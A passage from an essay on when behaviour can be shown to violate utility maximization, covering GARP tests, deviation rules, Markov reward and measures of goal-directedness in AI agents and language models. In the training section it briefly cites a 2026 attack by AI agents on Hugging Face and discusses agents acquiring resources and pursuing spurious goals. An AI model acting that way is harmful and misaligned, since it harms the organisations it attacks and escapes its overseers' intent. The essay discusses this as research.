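Our shopper example helps explain why. She fails if, in both weeks, she spends at least two-thirds of her money on the good that costs $2. Suppose there were 24 goods instead, half priced like rice and half like beans. To fail, she would still have to spend at least two-thirds of her money on the more expensive half each week. But if she divides her money at random among 24 goods, she will usually spend about the same amount on each half. Her chance of spending that much on the more expensive half falls from 33 per cent to about 5 per cent each week, so she would fail about once in 430 attempts instead of once in 9.

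Crawford and Tian simulated shoppers who faced prices as variable as those in a real dataset of groceries bought by 2,100 Denver-area households between 1993 and 1995. With 24 goods and 10 weeks, 99.96 per cent of possible behaviour satisfied GARP. Passing such a test would therefore be almost no evidence that a household was maximizing anything.

*Positively-homogeneous Konus-Divisia indices and their applications to demand analysis and forecasting* (2015) reports a similar problem with Hungarian trade statistics. To measure power, it keeps the recorded quantities and replaces the prices with random ones. By this measure, GARP has very low power, and it often holds even for groups of goods whose consumption has nothing to do with their prices. A stricter axiom, which requires that consumers would buy goods in the same proportions if they were richer, has much more power.

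Extra observations strengthen the test less than we might hope. In Crawford and Tian's simulations, 95 per cent of behaviour passes with 11 goods and 10 weeks. With 50 weeks, it takes only 20 goods to reach the same pass rate. Echenique, Lee and Shum note that GARP can also have low power if a person's spending varies a lot compared with prices. For example, if our shopper had spent $90 in the second week instead of $9, she couldn't have failed, because whatever she bought that week would have been unaffordable in the first.

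Assumptions about the utility function make a bigger difference. One is that goods fall into separable groups, like the cereals mentioned earlier. With 24 goods and 10 weeks, Crawford and Tian find that the proportion of behaviour that passes falls from 99.96 per cent to at most 73 per cent if there are three separable groups of eight goods. With six groups of four, it is at most 7 per cent. If utility is also the sum of the six groups' utilities, only 0.5 per cent passes.

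Experimenters can choose the budgets, and with few goods they can make the test very hard to pass by chance. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), which tests a language model, uses budgets on which 99.9 per cent of random choosers fail. However, people may fail such a test because of a single slip. In his lecture notes *Testing for Rationality*, Dean (2015) calls it an "unpleasant fact" that real people almost always violate GARP, and suggests measuring how far they are from satisfying it.

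Choi, Kariv and colleagues describe the main measure, an index that Afriat proposed in 1972. It runs from 0 to 1, and a person wastes at most a proportion of their money equal to 1 minus the index. Our shopper scores two-thirds when we judge each week separately, because we would have to cut her budget from $9 to $6 before buying the other basket would leave her with no money to spare.

Forgiving small mistakes is sensible, but it also makes the test easier to pass by choosing at random. Random answers pass one of Ellis and Freeman's checks for narrow bracketing 9 per cent of the time if the check requires exact consistency, but 41 per cent of the time if it allows two errors.

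It is also unclear whether these scores measure a general trait. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (2025) found no correlation between how consistent people were in experiments and how consistent they were in the supermarket. Adjusting for the power of the tests didn't change this result.

### When the observer doesn't know what the agent knew

The shopper who cared only about totals failed because she bought rice before it became cheaper. But if she had expected rice to become more expensive and beans to become cheaper, stocking up on rice in week 1 and waiting to buy beans would have made sense. We can't call her purchases a mistake without knowing something about the information she had.

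De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, ask what an observer can conclude without knowing this. The observer knows the agent's utility in every state of the world and sees what the agent does, but doesn't know its beliefs or what it learns between decisions. An observer can justify a sequence of actions if some beliefs and some series of news would make it part of an optimal plan. (The news can't depend on what the agent does.)

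In their first example, a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, or pull back after the first. The payoffs are as follows:

| State | Don't invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bad | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Suppose she invests and then pulls back. Not investing would have been better in both states, so her actions look dominated. But she may have received good news before the first round and bad news before the second. If she first thought the good state was 90 per cent likely, investing twice had an expected payoff of 1.6. If she later thought it only 10 per cent likely, investing again would have lowered her expected payoff from −1 to −1.6, so she was right to stop.

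Her critics compare one sequence of actions with another, but at the start she could only choose a plan for responding to news. To show that she made a mistake, they need what de Oliveira and Lamba call a deviation rule, which specifies what she should do instead for every sequence of actions she might take, using only what has happened so far. In every state, the rule must give a strictly better result than the observed sequence and no worse a result than any other sequence it replaces. "Don't invest if you are going to pull back" doesn't qualify, because she doesn't yet know whether she will pull back. She could follow "Don't invest", but it would leave her 2 worse off if she would have invested twice in the good state.

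Their second example does have a deviation rule. A firm must bet on one of two technologies, and earns 5 if it picks the right one and 3 if it picks the wrong one. It can wait and learn more, but waiting multiplies its payoff by δ, a number below 1. The firm can earn at most 5δ by waiting, while tossing a coin now earns it 4 on average, whichever technology is better. So if δ is less than 0.8, no information could justify waiting, and the firm should toss a coin whenever it is about to wait. If δ is 0.8 or more, waiting makes sense for a firm that thinks the technologies are equally promising and expects to find out which is better.

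De Oliveira and Lamba prove that an observer can't justify a sequence of actions if and only if some deviation rule dominates it. For a single decision, this is Wald and Pearce's result about beliefs and mixtures of actions. For longer sequences, it makes the claim behind the dominance test precise when the observer knows the agent's payoffs but not its information. The observer doesn't have to check every possible series of news, because a single dominating rule is enough to show that none would justify the actions.

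Knowing the payoffs doesn't guarantee that the agent can fail. In the investment example, the observer can justify all three sequences, so nothing a single executive does could refute the theory. Data on many firms in the same position could. Suppose a proportion q of those that invest pull back and lose 1. The others earn at most 2, so the average payoff from investing is at most

2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q.

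If q is more than 2/3, this is negative, and the firms would have done better not to invest at all. So if more than two-thirds of firms pull back, they can't all be maximizing expected profit, whatever each of them knew.

### Rewards that depend only on the current step

We could try to block Shah's construction by requiring the agent's utility to be a sum of rewards that each depend only on the current state and action. Computer scientists call such a reward function Markov, and reinforcement learning normally uses one.

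Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study which tasks a designer can specify in this way. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories. For each kind, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward function can express.

In one of their examples, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but it doesn't matter which. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and the reward function must make all four equally good and better than everything else. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then both moves are optimal in every square the two routes share. A robot that goes north from one of these squares and east from another has failed at the task, but it has made only optimal moves, so it earns as much reward as one that never turns.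 The designer can't penalize the turn, because the reward doesn't depend on which way the robot was going before.

To measure how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. Sets of very different policies were harder to express than sets of similar ones. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function or determine that none exists.

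These results concern which of several policies are acceptable, or how they rank, but an agent follows only one policy. So the results don't show that an observer could tell, just by watching an agent, that it has no Markov reward function. If the robot always goes north, a function that rewards going north fits its behavior. More generally, any policy that depends only on the current state has a Markov reward function that fits it, as we saw with rewards of 0 and −1.

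To get a refutation, we need further assumptions. Suppose an agent repeatedly goes through one of two doors into the same room. On the first occasion it pays $1 to use the left door when the right one is free, and on the second it pays $1 to use the right door when the left one is free. If the reward is a fixed value for each door minus the amount paid, then

value(left) − 1 ≥ value(right)

value(right) − 1 ≥ value(left),

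which is impossible. The agent may simply like to alternate. A reward that depended on which door it used last would fit, but we have excluded rewards of that kind.

Later work has explored relaxing the restriction. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reinterprets the examples from Abel and colleagues as preferences over sequences of states and actions, much as Ngo moved from momentary states to whole histories. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers an agent that should choose a different action in each of two states. No Markov reward function ranks the policies correctly, but a "reward machine", which keeps a limited record of what has happened, does. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that using several rewards at once instead of one can characterize any set of policies that don't randomize.

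This helps a designer, but when a tester adopts the richer forms of reward, an agent can fail the test in fewer ways.

### Is a failure the agent's fault or the tester's?

The tester chooses all of these restrictions, including that the agent has separable tastes, cares about totals and ignores which door it used last. The agent may not satisfy them, so when it fails the test, we can always reject the restriction and maintain that the agent has some other utility function. Hammond doubts even the assumption that more is better, since it is possible to have too much good wine.

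This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to have shown that an agent has no utility function of any kind, but it doesn't make the test empty. De Oliveira and Lamba say they are testing a "joint hypothesis" that the agent is rational and has a particular payoff function. If a firm waits when we think δ is 0.7, the joint hypothesis is false. Either the firm isn't maximizing expected profit or we are wrong about the cost of waiting.

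Scientists often have to assume that their instruments work in order to test a theory, so they check the instruments separately. We can check our assumptions in a similar way. The firm's accounts may show how much it loses by waiting. We can look in the shopper's cupboard to see whether she stores rice, and find out whether the shop advertised next week's prices. If she had both the rice and the advertisement, her purchases are harder to defend as a sensible way to obtain 5 kilos of each.

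We should be suspicious when someone changes a restriction only after the agent has failed. Suppose a friend of the shopper explains that she wanted rice in week 1 and beans in week 2. If he treats every week's food as a new good, he could have explained any other purchases the same way. If he instead says that she wants rice in odd weeks, when her son visits, then her purchases in weeks 1 and 3 should fit the same utility function. This explanation fails too if the prices in week 3 are the same as in week 2 and she again buys 1 kilo of rice and 4 of beans.

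A stronger restriction makes passing the test more informative but failing it less informative, so it doesn't always make the test better. Only 0.5 per cent of possible behaviour can pass with Crawford and Tian's six additive groups, so a shopper who passes gives us good evidence that the theory describes her. But if she fails, the most likely explanation is that we grouped her groceries wrongly, and she may well have a utility function that doesn't divide into those groups.

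## Can facts about how an agent works or was trained fix the right description?

A tester would be less likely to make mistakes like grouping a shopper's groceries wrongly if facts about the agent determined the choice units and the outcome description. Those facts might be the resources the agent depends on, what it would do in other situations, its training, or the mechanism that produces its choices.

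### Limited resources and other situations

A reviewer of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* told Shah it was misleading to say that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. The theorems start from a notion of resources and outcomes, and the reviewer thought they become empty only if we choose a trivial notion. Limited resources are everywhere, and even the bacterium E. coli has to use them efficiently, so we should be able to use the theorems to predict how it swims in search of food. If the predictions were wrong, we would learn something about the bacterium or about natural selection.

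Suppose a bacterium can reach either of two equally rich patches of food. Swimming to the nearer patch uses 1 unit of energy and swimming to the farther one uses 3, so a bacterium that goes to the farther patch gets the same food and ends up with 2 units less energy. It fails the test if an outcome consists of food and energy and the admissible functions increase with both. We have a reason to choose this description before we watch the bacterium swim, because a cell needs energy to survive.

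Shah accepted that the theorems have content in such cases. He said we have to add details about the resources, and assume that the agent doesn't care how it uses them but does care about something else they can affect. With a particular system, these additions are often easy and obvious. He was objecting to a more abstract argument, in which people try to infer how an AI system will behave from the fact that it is intelligent. The reviewer thought this was a fair answer, but still worried that readers of Shah's post would think the theorems harder to apply to real systems than they are.

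The reviewer also pointed out that we can often find out what a system would do in situations that never arise, which makes it harder to explain everything by preferences over whole histories. Shah agreed that the claim isn't empty if we have this information. But the information helps only if we also restrict what utility can be assigned to.

Suppose a delivery robot circles the block before reaching a customer and arrives with its battery 60 per cent full, when it could have driven straight there and arrived with 80 per cent. We run it in a simulator from every possible starting point, so we know its whole policy. If an outcome consists of the delivery and the remaining charge, no utility function that ranks more charge higher fits that policy. But if utility can attach to the robot's moves, Shah's construction assigns 1 to whatever the robot does in each situation, which fits the whole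 policy as easily as a single trip.

We could learn more by closing one of the streets the robot uses. If it finds another way around the block, it seems to be trying to circle the block. If it drives straight to the customer, the detour looks more like a habit of turning at a certain corner. But Shah's function fits both results, so the experiment is useful only if we have a reason to reject that function.

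One suggestion is to count two histories as different outcomes only if some agent or other optimizing process is likely to care about the difference. Suppose a robot twitches in a random sequence. Nobody is likely to care whether it twitches in that sequence, so we can't give it a utility function that rewards the sequence. This is like Broome's rule, except that it depends on what agents do care about instead of what they could rationally care about. To apply it, we need to know what agents want, including the one we are testing. For example, if the robot's designer had chosen the sequence as a secret signal, someone would care about it.

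### What training rewards

In a 2026 comment on Shah's post, now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Yudkowsky wrote that the post misses how the argument works. He argues that in almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes, a policy that pays to trade fruit in a circle will get a worse grade. The same goes for biological organisms, which is why they mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. Training would eliminate a preference for histories full of circular trades, even though such a preference is possible in principle.

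Suppose we train a program on the pizza swaps and grade it by the slice and the money it has at the end. Making all three swaps loses a penny, so it gets a lower grade than refusing them. Training changes the program in whatever direction improves its grade, so the program should gradually stop making the swaps. Training also gives the tester a reason to choose one description over another. The natural choice unit is the episode, the stretch of behaviour that gets a grade, and the natural outcome description is the list of features that affect the grade.

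Yudkowsky's practical example is the 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to carry it out. The attack suggests that these agents could pursue a result through many steps, but it is much weaker evidence that a single utility function would fit what they do elsewhere.

A reply to the comment separates two claims: that the agent cares about outcomes, and that a highly capable agent that cares about outcomes will behave in the ways people worry about, such as acquiring resources. Training can support the first claim, and according to the reply, developers already train systems that way, especially when they reward results that a program can check. But the evidence for that claim is then a fact about training. Coherence doesn't establish it, because an agent could satisfy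 its own preferences perfectly without caring about outcomes at all.

Omohundro had stated this premise openly in *The Basic AI Drives*. As Shah's post points out, the paper defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. The paper then argues that such a system will come to maximize a utility function.

The reply also describes a class of bratty teenagers playing a pretend stock market. They don't care how much play money they end up with, but they love making a share price match their favourite funny number. Anyone who wanted money would find easy profits everywhere, yet the teenagers are getting what they want. Another participant answered that the pranksters would soon run out of money, so players with more coherent methods would dominate the trading. That seems right if some players want to win and the pranksters can't get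 more money. If the teacher gives everyone new money each morning, the pranks can continue. Even if the pranksters go broke and other players set the prices, the pranksters' preference for funny numbers hasn't changed.

Training has similar limits. It doesn't discourage circles that lose nothing the grader measures, or circles in situations that never come up in training. It also doesn't remove a preference for certain actions if the grader rewards those actions directly, for example by giving marks for politeness.

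A trained agent may also care about something other than what earned its reward. Suppose we always put a mouse's cheese on the right during training. A mouse that wants cheese earns the same rewards as a mouse that has learned to turn right, so we can't tell from the training record which kind we have. We could find out by putting the cheese on the left. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) suggests a similar way to distinguish true goals from spurious ones. A true goal would still predict behaviour well when circumstances change, while a spurious goal might have predicted it before only because it coincided with the true one.

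### Pressure to become more coherent

Shah's construction fits a utility function to an agent's behaviour without using any facts about its internal workings. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thinks this leaves out something important. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there. The other is arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither partner will let the other choose. Both cars are behaving the same way, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

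Similarly, an agent's preferences may conflict even if an observer can invent a utility function that fits what it does. Grace's example is a software assistant that buys a gym membership for its user. The assistant agrees to a membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for an evening-only membership, when it could have had the ordinary membership for $5.

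A utility function could fit these choices if, say, the assistant likes talking to the gym's sales program. But suppose it wants its user to have a better membership and more money, and weighs the two inconsistently in different comparisons. Then it has a reason to change its behaviour, because it is giving up money it wants the user to have and getting nothing in return. Its makers and users may also have reasons to change it, and more coherent competitors may replace it. These pressures can make some behaviour much more likely, though they don't rule out any behaviour completely.

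Facts about how an agent works or was trained may also make some utility functions more plausible than others. Suppose a creature is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. If it is equally indifferent to selling at those prices, it might buy a red ball for fifteen and sell it for ten. Grace expects such a creature to settle on a consistent price, such as twelve blue balls, because that would be close to its original preferences. It is much less likely to start valuing a particular sequence of trades, or riding dolphins. She also guesses that agents will usually become more goal-directed as they become more coherent, because they will waste less effort working against themselves.

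This pressure depends on whose preferences we consider. A creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days isn't inconsistent, so it has no obvious reason to change, though its owner might see one. If you would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, but your AI system buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have done better together. Here the choice unit includes both your decisions and the system's.

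AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) claims only that there will be some pressure toward coherence, given some minimal goal-directedness to begin with. A twitching robot with nothing like preferences wouldn't be subject to it. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make the Allais choices, so hundreds of thousands of years haven't been enough to make us fully coherent. Grace also leaves open whether a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform, the same difficulty as with the pizza eater.

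Grace's argument gives us a good reason to look inside an agent, but we still need to know what counts as a preference there. She tentatively suggests that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances. This is sensible, but it is less help in describing what we find, because we first have to decide which outcomes and circumstances to treat as the same.

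### Is a utility function the simpler explanation?

Another approach is to compare a description that uses goals with one that doesn't. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) develop the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we treat something as having beliefs and desires when this helps us explain its behavior. They call a system an agent if we describe it by the function it optimizes, and a device if we describe directly how its outputs depend on its inputs.

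A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent. Its goal is just to win, while its network contains a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting".

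Orseau and colleagues start with equal probabilities for the two kinds of description and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D).

Here A is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over possible goals, and D is the probability of the behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over possible devices. These averages can give more weight to simpler goals and devices, for example by halving the weight for every extra bit in the shortest description of the goal or device.

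This gives us a reason to reject Shah's function. Suppose a robot's behaviour takes 100 bits to describe as a device, but only 90 bits if we say what it wants. If both descriptions predict perfectly, the odds favour the agent description by 2¹⁰ to 1, or about 1,000 to 1. Shah's function has no such advantage, because writing it down requires describing the robot's whole policy, which takes about 100 bits.

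To test the method, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is an agent, its goal is to reach one of the balloons, and it makes mistakes at some unknown rate. If it is a device, it responds only to its last move and what is in the cell in front of it.

We can apply their formulas to a simple case. Suppose the triangle is already heading right, the red balloon is ten cells ahead, and the other three balloons are in a line behind it. The triangle moves right ten times and reaches the red balloon.

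- **Agent.** The chance that it wants the red balloon is 1/4. If every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance of ten correct moves in a row is 1/11. Together they give 1/44. (The other goals add almost nothing.)
- **Device.** The triangle faces an empty cell nine times before it faces the balloon. An observer who doesn't know the device's rule gives the first move right a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6, and so on up to 9/12, as the pattern becomes clearer. These multiply to 1/220. The observer hasn't yet seen what the device does in front of a red balloon, so the last move has a probability of 1/4, for a total of 1/880.

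The behaviour is 20 times as likely if the triangle is an agent, so the probability that it is one is about 95 per cent. But if it then goes straight through the balloon and moves right ten more times, the odds become more than ten million to one that it is a device, unless we allow agents to change their goals.

In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues found that some paths were better described as an agent's and others as a device's. They could also still count something as an agent if it occasionally changed its goal. But they chose the four possible goals in advance, so the tester still had to supply an admissible class. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that the method had been tried only in small grids, and attempt a related one in more complex environments.

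The verdict can also depend on how we measure simplicity. One option Orseau and colleagues consider makes devices less probable if they take a long time to compute, but doesn't count the time agents spend planning. They warn that everything may then look like an agent, and suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of the utility function. If we doubled the penalty for the 90-bit agent above but not for the 100-bit device, the device would be much more probable. They call their definition relative because the answer depends on the observer's prior knowledge and on how efficiently the observer can use each kind of description.

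### How well does a utility function predict?

MacDermott and colleagues also start from Dennett's idea, but they compare the predictions of a utility function with random guessing. Suppose a mouse finds cheese on its left or right with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. If its utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, they model its behaviour as

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

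where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues its utility. If β is 0, it moves at random, and if β is very large, it almost always gets the cheese. The value that predicts this mouse best is ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8.

The mouse's score is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its actual moves, minus the same average for random guessing:

(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

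A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the two behaviours are equally unlikely to be accidental. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

This test is more forgiving than dominance, because a mouse can score well without being perfect. It is also more informative, because it measures how much a utility function helps us predict behavior. A utility function that depends only on things the agent can't affect always scores zero.

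If we don't know what the mouse wants, we can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. Choosing which variables these functions may depend on amounts to choosing an outcome description. If they may depend on the agent's own actions, and the class is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore leave the actions out. But if we leave out too many variables, we may miss what the agent is after. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that the agent has no goal.

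They tested the measure on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, in which an agent had to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. When they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The agents still behaved optimally, but their scores for the actual reward fell because many more policies would now do well. Their scores for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agents headed for the nearest goal squares and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the actual reward did.

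So the utility function that predicts best may not be the one an agent was trained to maximize. A theorem in the paper raises a similar problem. If an agent affects a distant result only through some nearer one, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the nearer result as towards the distant one. Someone who works hard this week to pay next week's rent will also seem to want the money in their account by Friday. This is useful for detecting goals without waiting years for the results, but it means a high score doesn't show that we have found what the agent ultimately wants.

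The method also requires running different policies in the agent's environment, so we can't apply it to a record of behaviour alone. And because it scores behaviour only in the situations the agent reaches, two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead to different situations.

### What counts as a choice for a language model?

Language models are a difficult case because almost everything they do is produce text. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a model is towards its own text wouldn't be very insightful, because this is like letting the mouse's utility depend on its own movements. The text has to affect something else, such as whether a program runs or a customer gets a refund, before we can ask whether the model pursues that result.

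We could instead ask a model what it would choose, as in the GPT budget experiment described earlier, and look for a utility function that fits the answers. The obvious choice unit is one prompt and its answer. If each question begins a new conversation and the model has no record of the others, it can't carry out a plan across its answers. If all the questions are in one conversation, an earlier answer can affect a later one, just as the shopper's first two pieces of fruit affected her third choice.

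Which utility functions fit an agent's choices also depends on whether outcomes include the wording of the options. Suppose we ask a model to choose between (A) tea and (B) coffee, and it answers "A". We swap the drinks, and it answers "A" again. If an outcome is just a drink, the only functions that fit make tea and coffee equally good. If an outcome includes the letter, a function that ranks A above B fits both answers. One of Shah's examples of an agent without goals always chooses the action that starts with the letter "A". We should vary the letters, the order and the phrasing, and check whether the drinks predict the answers, because otherwise a utility function that fits might only describe a preference for the letter "A".

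Even careful experiments may not identify a model's goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that experimenters could identify it in principle under strong assumptions. The agent would have to maximize its utility perfectly and generalize perfectly to new environments, and the experimenters would have to observe everything relevant and design the environments. The paper describes this as unlikely for language model agents.

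A model may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. The same paper describes a measure by Everitt and colleagues (2025) that accounts for how well a model can do the parts of a task. They found that goal-directedness in language models differed measurably from performance and generalized across tasks. So a dominated choice could come from a lack of skill or effort, and neither shows that the model has no consistent ranking of outcomes.

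### Looking at the mechanism

If an agent's behaviour doesn't settle which description is right, its mechanism might. Shah expects an agent that contains an explicit utility function, and maximizes it, to be goal-directed most of the time. The function would have to be fairly simple to be written down inside the agent, which rules out a list of what to do after every possible history. MacDermott and colleagues think reverse engineering a neural network might reveal which variables it is pursuing, though they describe this research as being at a very early stage. They plan to apply their measure to utility functions that depend on the network's internal states.

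If we found something inside the agent that looks like a goal or a forecast, we would still have to change it and see whether the agent's choices change with it. Shah imagines an agent with a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on what the agent does. For a robot that circles the block, we might find a number that goes up with each circuit, raise it artificially, and see whether the robot drives straight to the customer.

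But suppose we know exactly how a program works. When it faces Tversky and Kahneman's two decisions, it applies the square-root function to each separately and chooses A and D. Like a person who makes these choices, it may want money and forget to add up the totals, or it may care about each gain and loss separately. Both explanations fit the code, so reading it doesn't settle which is right.

We would need further evidence, such as a part of the program that checks the total and corrects the choices when it finds a loss. If there is such a part, the program is treating its own choices as a mistake. If there isn't, we could ask how it was trained. Its developers may have graded it on the total, in which case they have reason to call A and D an error. The grading is evidence of what they wanted the program to do, but we can learn what it computes from its code, and these facts support different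 outcome descriptions. The code is the better guide to the program's next choice, but the developers will care about the total when deciding whether to retrain it.
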